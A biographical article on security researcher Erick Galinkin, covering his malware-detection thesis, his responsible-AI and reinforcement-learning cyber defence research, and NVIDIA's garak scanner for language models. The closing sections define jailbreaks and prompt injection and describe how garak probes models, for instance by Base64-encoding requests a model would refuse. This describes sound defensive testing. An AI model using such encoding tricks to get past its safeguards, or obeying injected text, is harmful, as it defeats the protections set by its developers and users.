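# Erick Galinkin: from threat research and Rapid7 to AI security at NVIDIA

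## Netskope, Rapid7 and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 2019 to 2023

Erick Galinkin is a computer security researcher who specialises in artificial intelligence. He began in threat research, the study of malicious software and the people who spread it, then worked on AI at the security company Rapid7 and later moved to the chipmaker NVIDIA. RSA Conference's speaker page *Erick Galinkin*, from his Rapid7 years, describes his research as "applying security to AI, applying AI to security". The first means treating AI systems as targets that an attacker may want to fool, copy or break, and the second means using machine learning to catch malware or defend a network.

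A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt. A threat model describes who might attack a system and what they know, can do and want. Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it, with permission, to find its weaknesses. A red team working on a language model might try a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. It might also try prompt injection, which is text placed in the model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The user may be innocent, because the attacker's text can be in a web page or e-mail that the user asked the model to read. A guardrail is a check outside the model that screens its inputs or outputs and can block them.

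Galinkin's papers before 2023 deal mostly with classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as malicious and harmless. Language models play little part in these papers.

### Career to 2023

Galinkin's master's thesis at Johns Hopkins University, *Malicious Network Traffic Detection via Deep Learning* (2020), ends with a biographical sketch that is the fullest account of his early career. He joined the United States Air Force at the end of 2008 as a Chinese language analyst and served for six years, earning an associate's degree in Mandarin and a bachelor's degree in cybersecurity. In 2014 he became a research engineer at the networking company Cisco, and in 2017 he completed his first master's degree, in information assurance.

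Galinkin started in security by writing Snort rules and ClamAV signatures and reverse-engineering malware, he told Joe South in the podcast episode *Inside Offensive AI* (2025). Snort monitors network traffic for intrusions, and ClamAV scans files for viruses. Both rely heavily on patterns that analysts write in advance, so they are poor at detecting new attacks.

In September 2018 Galinkin enrolled at Johns Hopkins and started work as a security research scientist at Netskope, a cloud security company. His Netskope author page, *Erick Galinkin*, lists posts from 19 November 2019 and 9 January 2020. That January he joined Rapid7 as principal artificial intelligence researcher. According to a conference biography, InfoconDB's *Erick Galinkin*, he led the company's AI research team. By August 2020 he had accepted a place as a doctoral student at Drexel University.

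RSA Conference lists Galinkin as head of community engagement for the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition. Joshua Saxe, chief scientist at the security company Sophos, started the coalition in March 2020 so that security professionals could monitor and block attacks that used the pandemic as bait. It soon had about 4,000 volunteers, some far more active than others, according to TechTarget's *Volunteers join forces to tackle COVID-19 security threats*.

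### Detecting malware from the timing of packets

Galinkin had tried neural networks on malware before the thesis. *What is the Shape of an Executable?* (2019), which he presented at a conference on machine learning in information security, concerns convolutional networks, which slide a small filter, usually a rectangle, along the input to find local patterns. Galinkin tested other shapes and found meaningful similarity between the filter shapes for the three major operating systems. He later wrote in the thesis that raw bytes are generally not a robust basis for detecting malware, even with a filter shape tuned to the task.

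In his thesis, Galinkin asked whether an office network could detect an infected Android phone using only the timing of ping packets, the small messages that computers exchange to check a connection. Employees bring their own phones to work, and the network's owner cannot install antivirus software on them. The method depends on malware disturbing the ping timing enough for a classifier to detect.

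Two earlier researchers, Yu and Li, collected the data following a method developed by Lanier Watkins, Galinkin's co-adviser. They ran five trials on each of 98 legitimate applications and 120 pieces of malware. In each trial they recorded the arrival intervals of 100 ping packets, which gave 1,090 samples of 100 numbers each.

Galinkin prepared four versions of this dataset. The first kept the raw intervals. The second used the Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence as a mixture of frequencies, and the third used a wavelet transform, which also tracks when each frequency occurs. Both transforms are invertible, so anyone with the output can compute the original numbers. The fourth reduced each sample of 100 intervals to seven summary statistics, such as the mean, variance and maximum, from which nobody can recover the intervals.

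He then trained several kinds of classifier. One was a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, in which each neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer. He also built a convolutional network and two variants that apply a Fourier or wavelet transform inside their layers. For comparison, he used two older methods with their default settings. A random forest averages the votes of many decision trees, and a support vector classifier fits a boundary between the two classes. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

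| Classifier | Raw | Fourier | Wavelet | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 63.40 | 59.88 | 61.95 | 55.14 |
| Convolutional network | 72.89 | 70.81 | 70.77 | – |
| Network with Fourier layers | 63.27 | – | – | – |
| Network with wavelet layers | 74.85 | – | – | – |
| Random forest | 80.28 | 79.63 | 79.80 | 76.91 |
| Support vector classifier | 65.77 | 55.28 | 55.28 | 55.28 |

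The random forest performed best on every version of the data, and it is also quicker to train and easier to interpret than a neural network. Malware made up about 55 percent of the samples, so a program that called everything malicious would score about 55 percent. The support vector classifier did little or no better than that on three of the four datasets, as did the fully connected network on the summaries. Even a score of 80 percent would be hard to tolerate on a real network, where harmless applications vastly outnumber malicious ones and would set off many false alarms. Galinkin acknowledged that the mix was unrealistic but accepted it because he preferred false alarms to missed malware.

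The networks with built-in transforms were meant to save time. By the convolution theorem, convolving two signals is equivalent to multiplying their Fourier transforms, and multiplication takes less computation. On data this small, transforming back and forth took more time than the multiplication saved. A training step took 54 microseconds in the ordinary convolutional network, 143 with Fourier layers and 228 with wavelet layers. Galinkin concluded that the technique loses no accuracy and may be worthwhile on large images, but in his own malware results the Fourier version scored almost ten points below the ordinary convolutional network.

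### Why an invertible transformation adds nothing

Galinkin had expected the transforms to help by extracting useful features from the raw intervals. They made little difference to the neural networks, and he turned to information theory for an explanation.

The starting point is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a label Y, which here is either "malware" or "harmless", it is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). With a 55–45 split that comes to about 0.99 bits, close to the uncertainty of a coin toss. Mutual information measures how much of this uncertainty disappears once someone has seen the data X:

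I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing X. A good detector needs data with high mutual information.

Let X′ = ψ(X), where ψ is a smooth transformation with a unique inverse. Galinkin calls ψ a homeomorphism and proves by a change of variables that I(X′;Y) = I(X;Y). The transformation stretches or squeezes the data space, which multiplies the joint probability density of X′ and Y and the density of X′ alone by the same factor. Mutual information depends on the logarithm of a ratio between these densities, so the factor cancels. Less formally, someone with the Fourier version of a sample can always recover the raw version, so both versions give exactly the same information about whether the phone is infected.

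A transformation without an inverse can lose or preserve information but cannot add it. This is the data processing inequality: if Z comes from X alone, then I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). The seven summary statistics are an example, and no classifier did better with them than with any other version of the data.

To test whether the networks behaved as the theory suggests, Galinkin trained them for 1,000 passes through the data. After each pass, he estimated how much information every layer held about the input and about the label. The output layers ended with nearly the same estimates for the raw, Fourier and wavelet data. The estimates for the fully connected network's hidden layers never changed, although those layers' weights kept changing and the network's error kept falling. This second finding is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an estimate of this kind is at its maximum whenever a layer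 gives every sample its own distinct pattern of activity, whatever the layer has learned. The hidden layers did sit in the upper right corner of the plot of these estimates.

He repeated the experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Every combination of network and data scored between 97.73 and 99.11 percent, and the convolutional network's results on the three versions differed by 0.01 points. These results fit the theory, but MNIST is an easy test that leaves little room for differences.

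The theorem concerns how much information the data contain, not whether a particular method can find it. In the table, the support vector classifier's score fell from 65.77 to 55.28 percent when it received Fourier or wavelet data, even though the information content was exactly the same. Galinkin conjectured that invertible transformations do not affect a neural network's ability to learn, and left a rigorous proof to future work.

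He suggests that some tasks need human-designed features to give the network enough information. This practical advice is harder to reconcile with the mathematics because, by the data processing inequality, reworking the same 100 intervals cannot add information. Better features could make the existing information easier to find, and new measurements could add to it.

### Automated checks for models in deployment

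In the summer he finished his thesis, which uses machine learning as a detector, Galinkin was also writing about models as targets. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit that promotes public understanding of AI ethics, posted Abhishek Gupta and Galinkin's *Green Lighting ML* (2020) on 19 July. Gupta was the institute's founder and an engineer at Microsoft. Galinkin listed both the institute and Rapid7 as his affiliations, and he and Gupta are credited equally.

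Gupta and Galinkin's short workshop paper is about what can go wrong when data scientists hand a model to the engineers who put it into service. Those engineers think about uptime and scale, and they often know little about the model's weak points. They may not consider that an outsider could copy the model by querying it, or reconstruct some of its training data from its answers (model inversion). The paper cites a Microsoft survey of 28 companies, ten of them in cybersecurity, which found that 22 did nothing to secure their machine learning systems.

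Documentation ought to close this gap. Researchers had designed standard forms for describing models and datasets, and many papers cited them, but few teams filled them in. Gupta and Galinkin suspect that the forms are too much work. People have to write them by hand, nobody enforces their use, and without common standards the finished documents are of limited use to readers. They present this as a hypothesis and did not survey developers to test it.

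Gupta and Galinkin's remedy borrows from software development, where automated tools test each new version of a program and show a green light if it passes. Engineers are more likely to trust that light than to read a long document. The two propose building security and ethics checks into the same pipeline, through a tool such as MLflow, which manages machine learning projects. A developer could then see at a glance whether a model had passed a test such as resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. They also point to Deon, a tool that provides a configurable ethics checklist covering data storage, modelling and deployment.

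Gupta and Galinkin still had two large pieces to build: a prototype, which they wanted to try out with a few early adopters, and a risk score for models. The closest existing measure covered only how far a network unintentionally memorises its training data, and they wanted a score that also reflected theft, inversion and adversarial attack. The score would be the harder part. They describe weaknesses in models as often unknown and difficult to test for, and a green light covers only the weaknesses that someone has written a test for.

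Galinkin also contributed to the institute's regular survey of the field, *The State of AI Ethics Report*. Volume 4 (2021) credits him as an outside contributor for his summary of "The Secret Revealer", a paper on model inversion that he had cited in his thesis.

### A development lifecycle borrowed from security

Two years later, Galinkin fully developed the idea of applying security practice to AI ethics in a paper he wrote alone. *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (Galinkin, 2022) begins with the requirements that practitioners and legislators usually set for a responsible AI system. It should satisfy some measure of fairness, and people should be able either to understand the model directly or to get an explanation of its decisions.

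He sees problems with all of these. Fairness has no single definition, and some versions of it are computationally intractable. Even a simple model becomes unreadable with enough inputs. Explanations can also mislead. Galinkin cites work by Slack and colleagues showing that a developer can keep a biased classifier and still get innocuous explanations from popular tools. Other research found that explanations make users more confident in a prediction even when the explanation is wrong.

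Software security had faced a similar problem. Formal verification tries to prove that a program behaves as intended on every possible input. No general procedure can do this for all programs, and when a proof is possible, it often takes more engineering than the software itself. Most developers therefore skip it. They look for flaws at several stages of development and prepare to respond to the ones they miss. Galinkin proposes handling the harms of AI systems the same way, with a five-step cycle.

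1. **Planning and review.** Before anyone writes code, the team studies what went wrong in earlier systems and decides what it would do if it had to switch the new one off.
2. **Design review.** The team traces data through the whole system. It asks how it would notice incoming data drifting away from the training data, whether its logs would help it find a reported fault, and which actions follow automatically from a prediction.
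3. **Harm modelling.** This extends threat modelling, which asks how an attacker might get in, to the ways the system could hurt people. The harm may come from the system or from one user acting through it against another, for instance by corrupting the data from which the model learns.
4. **Penetration testing.** Testers attack the system as a hostile user would, and also look for bias. They need the complete system, because a later processing step may correct a bias in the model or make it worse.
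5. **Incident response.** When someone reports a harm, the team limits the damage, finds the cause and fixes it. What it learns feeds into the next round of planning.

Galinkin gives an example from malware detection of a risk that harm modelling can identify. A well-known dataset of Windows programs records the language of the computer on which each piece of malware was built. A model might learn to treat Chinese as a sign of malice and block legitimate software and websites for Chinese speakers. Galinkin writes that the team might still decide the benefits justify deployment, but it would know about the risk and could recognise the problem if complaints came in. A review can also end with a decision not to use AI at all.

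He acknowledges that the framework assumes a team can identify a harm and, with enough care, resolve it, and that organisations want to find harms to their users and will spend effort on fixing them. It also assumes that they have the necessary skills, which he says most organisations lack; in one survey, only 3 of 28 carried out security assessments of their machine learning systems.

The analogy with security is probably weakest in its assumption about motives. A company that suffers a breach is usually one of the victims and has its own reasons to prevent another, whereas a company whose product harms its users may lose nothing or even profit. Galinkin comes close to this point when he discusses teenagers harmed by the promotion of eating disorders on social media. He does not expect the companies to compensate them directly.

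Security engineers also tend to agree on what counts as a vulnerability, while people disagree about harms and how serious they are. Galinkin suggests that Twitter's image-cropping tool, which critics accused of a "male gaze", could stay in service during an investigation, whereas a discriminatory sentencing tool might have to be suspended. These are reasonable moral judgements, but security practice offers little help in making them. The framework also remained a proposal, and the paper contains no trial of it in a working organisation.

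Others later applied the lifecycle idea to the most capable general-purpose models. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) suggests six phases, from planning and data collection to staged deployment and monitoring. It leaves the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to choose the priority activities in each phase.

### Everyday work at Rapid7

Much of what Galinkin published at Rapid7 had little to do with AI. The company's author page, *Posts by Erick Galinkin*, lists twelve blog posts, mostly about ransomware or newly disclosed software flaws. One instead uses Santa's list of naughty and nice children to explain attacks on machine learning. He also presented a Rapid7 webinar on such attacks, *AI and Your Attack Surface*, in May 2021.

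His October 2022 post "Keep Calm and Stop Saying 'Text4Shell'" covered CVE-2022-42889, a flaw in a Java text-processing library. The nickname recalled Log4Shell, a far-reaching flaw in another Java library that had caused alarm the previous December. The post originally reported that Java 15 and later were safe because they no longer included the JavaScript engine that the known attack used. A researcher then demonstrated an attack through a different engine, JEXL, and a correction dated 18 October stated that attackers could exploit the flaw on any version of Java with a suitable engine. Rapid7 had also corrected his 2021 post on the Windows flaw PrintNightmare, because the attack code in circulation turned out to target a different vulnerability from the one first named.

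In 2023 Galinkin reported that nearly 19,000 ESXi servers were probably still vulnerable to CVE-2021-21974, which criminals were exploiting in the ESXiArgs ransomware campaign. ESXi is VMware's software for running many virtual machines on one physical server, so a single successful attack can disable many systems. VMware had released a fix in February 2021.

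## Doctoral research at Drexel on attackers, defenders and automated defence

While writing about ransomware for Rapid7, Galinkin was also a doctoral student in computer science at Drexel University in Philadelphia. He studied autonomous cyber defence, or software that investigates and responds to network attacks without waiting for a person. The field has no single agreed definition, but such software takes over at least some of the work of human defenders, according to *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

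People still handle most responses to attacks. Many companies have security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) systems, but these mostly follow if-then rules that experts write. Galinkin wanted to train agents that learn how to respond.

Galinkin defended his dissertation, *Strategic reinforcement learning agents for autonomous cyber defense*, on 17 November 2025, according to Drexel University's *2025-26 Doctoral Defenses*. His advisers, Spiros Mancoridis and Emmanouil Pountourakis, chaired the committee. Drexel has awarded him the doctorate, according to its record of the dissertation, so NVIDIA's author page, which still lists him as a student there, is out of date.

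### Games and learning agents

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions each can take, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

Network security needs a more complicated kind of game because the players have private information, such as what they want, which the economist John Harsanyi called a player's type. The state of the network also changes with both players' actions and with chance, and each player sees only part of it. Galinkin's main model, a partially observable stochastic Bayesian game, includes all of these features. It has no known general solution, so he relied on simulation and reinforcement learning.

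Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which may be negative. Over many rounds, it adjusts its policy to collect as much total reward as possible. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one.

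Galinkin mostly used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it. PPO limits the size of each change so that a few lucky rounds do not drastically alter the policy. In his experiments, an attacker and a defender learned by playing against each other, which makes training less stable because each faces an opponent that keeps changing.

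### Ransomware as a lottery

The earliest of these papers uses a much simpler model. Galinkin (2021), in *Winning the Ransomware Lottery*, looks at ransomware from the criminals' side. A gang spends c on each attack. If the victim pays a ransom x, the gang's payoff is x − c, and otherwise it is −c. Let p be the probability that an attack succeeds and the victim pays. The expected payoff is then

p(x − c) + (1 − p)(−c) = px − c

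An attack is therefore worth launching, on average, whenever px > c. Galinkin compares this to a lottery because the gang can buy many cheap tickets and does not need to plan around any particular victim. For the same reason, he does not define a payoff for the defender and assumes only that victims are more likely to refuse to pay if restoring their systems costs much less than the ransom.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack costs $5,000 and the ransom is $100,000. Half of attacks succeed, and 40 percent of the victims then pay, so p is 0.2 and the gang makes $15,000 per attack on average. If backups make it easier to refuse and only 8 percent of victims pay, p falls to 0.04 and the gang loses an average of $1,000 per attack, even though the ransom and the cost of attacking stay the same.

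Galinkin estimated that gangs operate far above the break-even point. He set the cost of an attack at $4,200: $3,000 for the ransomware, $400 for access to the victim's machines and $800 for a loader, a small program that installs the ransomware. Industry reports suggested that 54 percent of attacks succeeded in encrypting data and that 56 percent of victims paid, which makes p about 0.30. A gang would need a ransom of only about $13,900 to break even, while estimates of the average payment ranged from $170,404 to $312,493.

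On these figures, the expected profit is between about $47,000 and $90,000 per attack. Galinkin gives the upper figure as about $171,000, but that calculation leaves out the 54 percent success rate. The profit would disappear if the share of victims who pay fell to between 2.5 and 4.6 percent. He suggests that gangs might give up sooner, since halving the payment rate would cut the profit to what a software engineer in Europe earns. That comparison is misleading because it compares the profit from one attack with a year's salary. The inputs are also rough, because the 56 percent figure comes from a Kaspersky report on consumers, while the ransoms were paid by organisations.

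The conclusion about backups depends less on the exact numbers. Galinkin sees little prospect of lowering the value of ransoms, because criminals could switch from cryptocurrency to gift cards. He sees little prospect of raising attackers' costs either, because illegal markets survive repeated police action. Insurance helps the victim but still pays the attacker. He therefore focuses on making victims less likely to pay, and considers off-site backups the best way to do that. One company's backups make little difference to a gang that attacks thousands of companies, so he wants governments to subsidise them. He also suggests changing the American tax rules that let companies deduct ransom payments. Backups are less useful against gangs that also steal data and threaten to publish it, a tactic the model does not cover.

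### What the defender can observe

The dissertation identifies four "fatal flaws" in earlier research on autonomous defence. One is about how much of the network's true state the players can see. Real defenders see alerts rather than the infections themselves, and in surveys that Galinkin cites, 20 to 32 percent of alerts were false.

*Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and colleagues, 2022) models this problem as a small game. The attacker infects one computer per turn on an infinite network and can leave at any time. The defender sees only a running count of alerts and can either wait or shut the network down. If the attacker leaves first, it scores one point for each infected computer and the defender loses the same number. If the defender shuts down first, both score zero. The defender's best move would be to shut down immediately,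 so the researchers added a very large penalty for shutting down when no attacker is present.

Each attack triggers an alert with probability p, and a false alert occurs with probability q whether or not anyone is attacking. The chance of an alert during an attack is therefore 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), or p + q − pq. An attacker will make 1/p moves, on average, before triggering a true alert. The defender works out how many alerts of either kind to expect by then and shuts down when the count reaches that threshold:

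Th = ⌊⌈1/p⌉ (p + q − pq)⌋

The half-brackets round 1/p up and the final result down. For example, if p is 0.2 and q is 0.3, the threshold is 5 × 0.44 = 2.2, which rounds down to two alerts.

In the simulations, the attacker's score depended mainly on p. The false alert rate made little difference unless it was far higher than the detection rate. Galinkin and colleagues concluded that defenders might accept more false alarms in return for better detection. Their evidence for this is incomplete, because every simulated game included an attacker and the penalty for a needless shutdown never applied. In the example above, false alerts alone would reach the threshold in fewer than seven turns on average, and the defender would shut down a healthy network.

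Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024), in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, recognised this problem. They replaced the fixed threshold with μ, the defender's running estimate of the probability that an attacker is present. The chance of an alert on any one computer is then

(1 − μ)q + μ(p + q − pq)

A network of 50 computers with a false alert rate of 0.1 will produce five alerts per time step even when nobody is attacking it. Five alerts are therefore no reason to act, but the defender should grow more suspicious if the number stays above five. The defender responds once μ passes a threshold that reflects its tolerance for risk.

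### What the attacker knows of the network

Galinkin and colleagues also used the 2022 game to measure the value of information to an attacker, testing 400 combinations of p and q with a million trials for each. An attacker who could see the alert count and knew the threshold scored 9.47 on average. An attacker who knew p and q but could not see the count averaged 3.82, and one who knew none of this, but had ten attempts to learn when to leave, averaged 2.38.

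Security researchers often assume an attacker who knows everything, reasoning that a defence against the worst case will also handle easier ones. *The Price of Pessimism* tests that assumption with learning agents in YAWNING-TITAN, an open-source simulator from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Each computer in the simulator is a node that a basic attack has a certain probability of compromising. The attacker can also use a zero-day attack, which exploits an unknown flaw and always works but carries a higher penalty. The defender can scan for infections, make a node harder to attack, or restore it to its original state.

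Galinkin and colleagues modified the simulator to add false alerts and let the attacker learn as well. They used randomly connected networks of 50 nodes. The attacker, a ransomware gang, won by controlling more than 80 percent of the network. The defender won by removing the attacker or surviving until time ran out.

The researchers trained two defenders. The "optimistic" defender trained against an attacker that could see only the nodes it controlled and their neighbours, while the "pessimistic" defender trained against one that could see everything the defender saw. Each defender then played 500 evaluation games against each kind of attacker. Both also faced NSARed, a scripted attacker that neither had trained against.

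The optimistic defender earned more reward on average and was more consistent across opponents. Both defenders did well against NSARed, which suggests that training against a learning opponent prepares an agent for a scripted one. The two defenders also chose actions in different proportions. The table lists the actions from cheapest to most expensive.

| Action | Pessimistic defender | Optimistic defender |
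|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 1.4% |
| Scan | 3.22% | 3.19% |
| Reduce vulnerability | 16.1% | 20.68% |
| Make node safe | 38.83% | 41.33% |
| Restore node | 41.85% | 33.4% |

The pessimistic defender used more of its turns to restore nodes, the most resource-intensive response, and fewer for prevention. This makes sense against an attacker that can see the defender's alerts and must be stopped quickly, but it wastes effort when the attacker is less informed or the alert is false.

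Training against such a strong opponent also affected what the agent learned to aim for. A win earned 5,000 points, and a loss subtracted at most 100, plus the points deducted for the actions taken. An agent that hardly ever wins gets little practice at winning and can improve its score more easily by losing fewer points. The pessimistic defender learned to do this, and its scores against the attacker it had trained with clustered just below zero. Training it for up to 10,000 rounds instead of about 3,000 made its results worse.

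This makes the "price of pessimism" harder to interpret. In game theory, a worst-case strategy does as well as possible against the strongest opponent and gives up some reward against weaker ones. The pessimistic defender had not found such a strategy because its training had stalled. The lost reward therefore reflects both the defender's caution and the learning algorithm's failure, and a better algorithm might reduce it. The result is good evidence against using PPO to train a defender only on an all-knowing attacker, but it does not show that planning for the worst case is a mistake in general.

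Galinkin and colleagues also tried to make the attacker's uncertainty more realistic. Their attacker mixed three sets of action probabilities: its usual ones (P), those suited to a passive defender (P_best) and those suited to an all-seeing defender (P_worst). The mixture is

γP + (1 − γ)[(1 − m)P_best + mP_worst]

Here γ is the attacker's confidence in its usual behaviour, and m is its guess at how strongly the defender suspects an intrusion. Each time the attacker saw the defender respond, it lowered γ and updated m. The optimistic defender did slightly better against this attacker than against the original versions, but the pessimistic defender did significantly worse when the attacker had limited knowledge.

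Others have continued to study the same variable. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) compares an attacker who sees exactly where the defender has placed protection with one who must estimate it from the defender's past behaviour.

### What the defender knows of the attacker

Defenders usually do not know who is attacking them or why, but researchers often fix the attacker's goal in advance. In *Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) trained defenders against two types of attacker that had the same actions available and differed only in their goals. A ransomware gang wanted 80 percent of the network, while an advanced persistent threat (APT), a skilled intruder who pursues a particular target, wanted the data on a single valuable node.

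The researchers trained four defenders in YAWNING-TITAN. One specialised in ransomware and another in the APT. An "alternating" defender faced one of the two attackers at random in each round. A "hierarchical" defender also faced a random attacker each round, but it had a separate policy for each attacker type and a manager network that chose between them at regular intervals. All four detected 60 percent of attacker activity and mistook harmless activity for an attack 10 percent of the time.

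All four defenders lost most of their games. The best result was the alternating defender's 31 percent win rate against ransomware. No defender won more than 4.6 percent of its games against the APT attacker, which learned to find its target quickly and left little time to respond. Across both attackers, the hierarchical defender won 17.6 percent of games and the alternating defender 17.25 percent. Galinkin and colleagues attribute the low rates partly to the detection settings, and expect better detection or fewer false alerts to help.

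The defenders that had met both attackers still did better overall than the specialists. The hierarchical defender had the highest mean reward, at 383.28, but the alternating defender led on the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores, with −326.01 against −369.52. A win always scored higher than a loss, so a defender that won less than a quarter of its games had all its wins discarded. For most of these defenders, the interquartile mean therefore reflects only how badly they scored in the games they lost.

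Galinkin and colleagues also claim that defenders' skills transfer to unfamiliar attackers, citing the APT specialist's performance against ransomware. Elsewhere in the paper, they call the same defender's interquartile result against ransomware "truly poor". Their case for training on several attackers is stronger.

*Adaptive Cyber Defense Through Hybrid Learning* (2025) takes a different approach to the same goal. It combines reinforcement learning with supervised learning, which trains a model on examples with known answers, to move from specialised defenders to more general ones.

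### Networks that change size

Galinkin's networks had different connections in each game, but in these experiments they always had 50 nodes. An ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of inputs, so an agent built for 50 computers cannot take in information about a fifty-first. Real networks change size throughout the day as laptops and virtual machines join and leave.

The dissertation deals with this by adding a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, which can process inputs of varying length. The transformer converts the current state of the computer network into a form the agent can use, however many computers there are. According to the abstract, this allows the agents to operate while the network changes. King, Bowman and Huang (2025) take another approach to generalisation in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement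 Learning Agents*, where their agents work on a graph of the network.

### From simulators to working networks

Galinkin writes in his dissertation's abstract that his contributions "bridge the gap" between academic research and what security staff need. He removed several assumptions that would make an agent useless in practice, such as the assumption that it can see every infection. But he trained his agents in simulators, YAWNING-TITAN and the more detailed CybORG, and in none of the experiments described here did an agent defend a working network.

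The difference matters because YAWNING-TITAN simplifies both the attack and the response. A node has a vulnerability score and is either compromised or not. A real intruder might steal a password, read e-mail or hide in a cloud account, and the simulator cannot represent these steps. Restoring a node deducts a fixed number of points, whereas restoring a hospital's database server could interrupt treatment. Galinkin and his co-authors acknowledge that the simulator's limited node states make it hard to add attackers with different techniques. The defender also loses more than 80 percent of its simulated games, so it is far from ready for deployment. The research has made the setup of the problem more realistic, but it has not yet shown that the agents would work.

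Reinforcement learning now competes with language models as a basis for automated defence. *COHORT* (2026) divides autonomous defenders into four types, based on scripts, planning, reinforcement learning and language models. It describes reinforcement learning agents as opaque and hard to move from one environment to another, the problem Galinkin was trying to solve. A language model already has general knowledge of computer systems from its training and can explain its actions in words. Agent-NIRS, for example, uses one to write firewall rules in response to intrusion alerts, while other researchers combine language models with reinforcement learning. Researchers have tested these systems in simulators, in SOAR pipelines and on cyber ranges, which are practice networks for security exercises. A SOAR pipeline is closer to a company's everyday tools than YAWNING-TITAN is, but success there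 does not guarantee safe behaviour on a live network.

In *The Price of Pessimism*, Galinkin and his co-authors expected humans to carry out attacks for the foreseeable future. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues date the first documented autonomous cyber attack to September 2025, about a year after *The Price of Pessimism* appeared. They argue that the technical robustness, human trust and governance needed to use AI agents responsibly in cyber operations are still underdeveloped.

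Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injections, which can be hidden in the logs and files they read during an investigation. Galinkin's simulated defenders did not have this weakness because they received only numbers describing alerts and connections.

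## NVIDIA: garak and the testing of language models

Galinkin left Rapid7 for NVIDIA in 2023 or the first half of 2024. The paper *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, June 2024) lists NVIDIA as his affiliation. NVIDIA's author page describes him as a research scientist who works on the security assessment and protection of LLMs.

He also belongs to the NVIDIA AI Red Team. Lynch and Harang (2025) list him as one of its ten members in *From Prompts to Pwns*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference. Galinkin had spoken there in August 2024, according to Black Hat's speaker page.

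The bibliography site csauthors.net lists him as an author of two 2025 papers on NVIDIA's language models, Nemotron-H and Nemotron Nano 2. Such papers have very long author lists, so the credit alone does not show what he worked on.

### The origins of garak

Much of Galinkin's published work at NVIDIA involves garak (Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit), an open-source tool that sends test attacks to a language model and scores the replies. Leon Derczynski, a professor at the IT University of Copenhagen, developed it in spring 2023 during a sabbatical at the University of Washington and released it that June. He later joined NVIDIA, which has hosted the project since November 2024. Galinkin and Gupta had proposed automated security checks for every new model in 2020, and garak does some of this for language models.

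Galinkin is the second of five authors on the 2024 paper and has contributed code to garak since at least 2023. According to the release notes for version 0.9.0.10, dated 20 December 2023 in piwheels' *garak*, he added a probe based on AutoDAN, a method for generating new jailbreaks automatically, and two components that disguise prompts by encoding them. He is not listed among the first-time contributors, so he had probably started earlier.

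In October 2024, he wrote documentation for garak 0.10.0 on how to contribute new probes. Version 0.12.0 (2025) added his audio probes and a connector for models that accept sound.

### A scan from start to finish

Derczynski and his co-authors modelled garak on Nmap, a program that maps a computer network by sending packets and analysing the responses. garak sends prompts instead of packets. Its *Key Concepts and Classes* describes the parts that handle each stage.

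Suppose a company wants to test a customer service chatbot before releasing it. A **generator** connects garak to the chatbot and handles the login and network connection, so the rest of the program only has to pass in prompts and receive text. A **harness** coordinates the run and loads the probes and the detectors each probe needs.

A **probe** tries to trigger one kind of failure. In this example, it has 40 prompts that ask for something the chatbot should refuse. The company also switches on a **buff**, which alters prompts before garak sends them. This buff rewrites each prompt in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A model may comply with an encoded request that it would refuse in plain English.

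A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so garak collects five replies per prompt by default, or 200 replies for 40 prompts. A **detector** then checks every reply for the failure. Some detectors search for keywords, and others are machine learning classifiers. If the detector flags 30 replies, the **evaluator** records 170 passes, which makes the attack success rate 15 percent.

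That figure hides how the hits are distributed. An attacker can usually try again, so a prompt that works once in five attempts is still useful. garak's *Reporting* describes a second measure, hit@k, which estimates the chance that at least one of k replies to a prompt will be a hit. For a prompt with n replies and c hits, the estimate is

hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. garak averages the result over all prompts. If the 30 hits came from six prompts that worked every time, hit@5 is 6/40, or 15 percent. If 30 different prompts each worked once, it is 30/40, or 75 percent. The attack success rate is the same in both cases, but the second chatbot has many more openings for a patient attacker.

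The report also compares the chatbot with a reference set of recently tested models. According to garak's *Calibration*, this comparison uses a Z-score, the number of standard deviations the chatbot's pass rate is above or below the reference average. If the reference models pass 75 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the chatbot's 85 percent gives it a Z-score of +1. A chatbot can have a good Z-score and still perform badly if the reference models did worse.

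Finally, garak saves a log of every prompt, reply and verdict, a separate log of the hits, and a summary page. Someone still has to read the hits and decide which ones matter.

### Exploration instead of a benchmark

Derczynski and colleagues argue that benchmarks, which give every model the same test and rank the scores, are a poor way to assess security. A benchmark's designer must already know which weaknesses to look for and how to trigger them, whereas a red team is supposed to find problems the developers overlooked.

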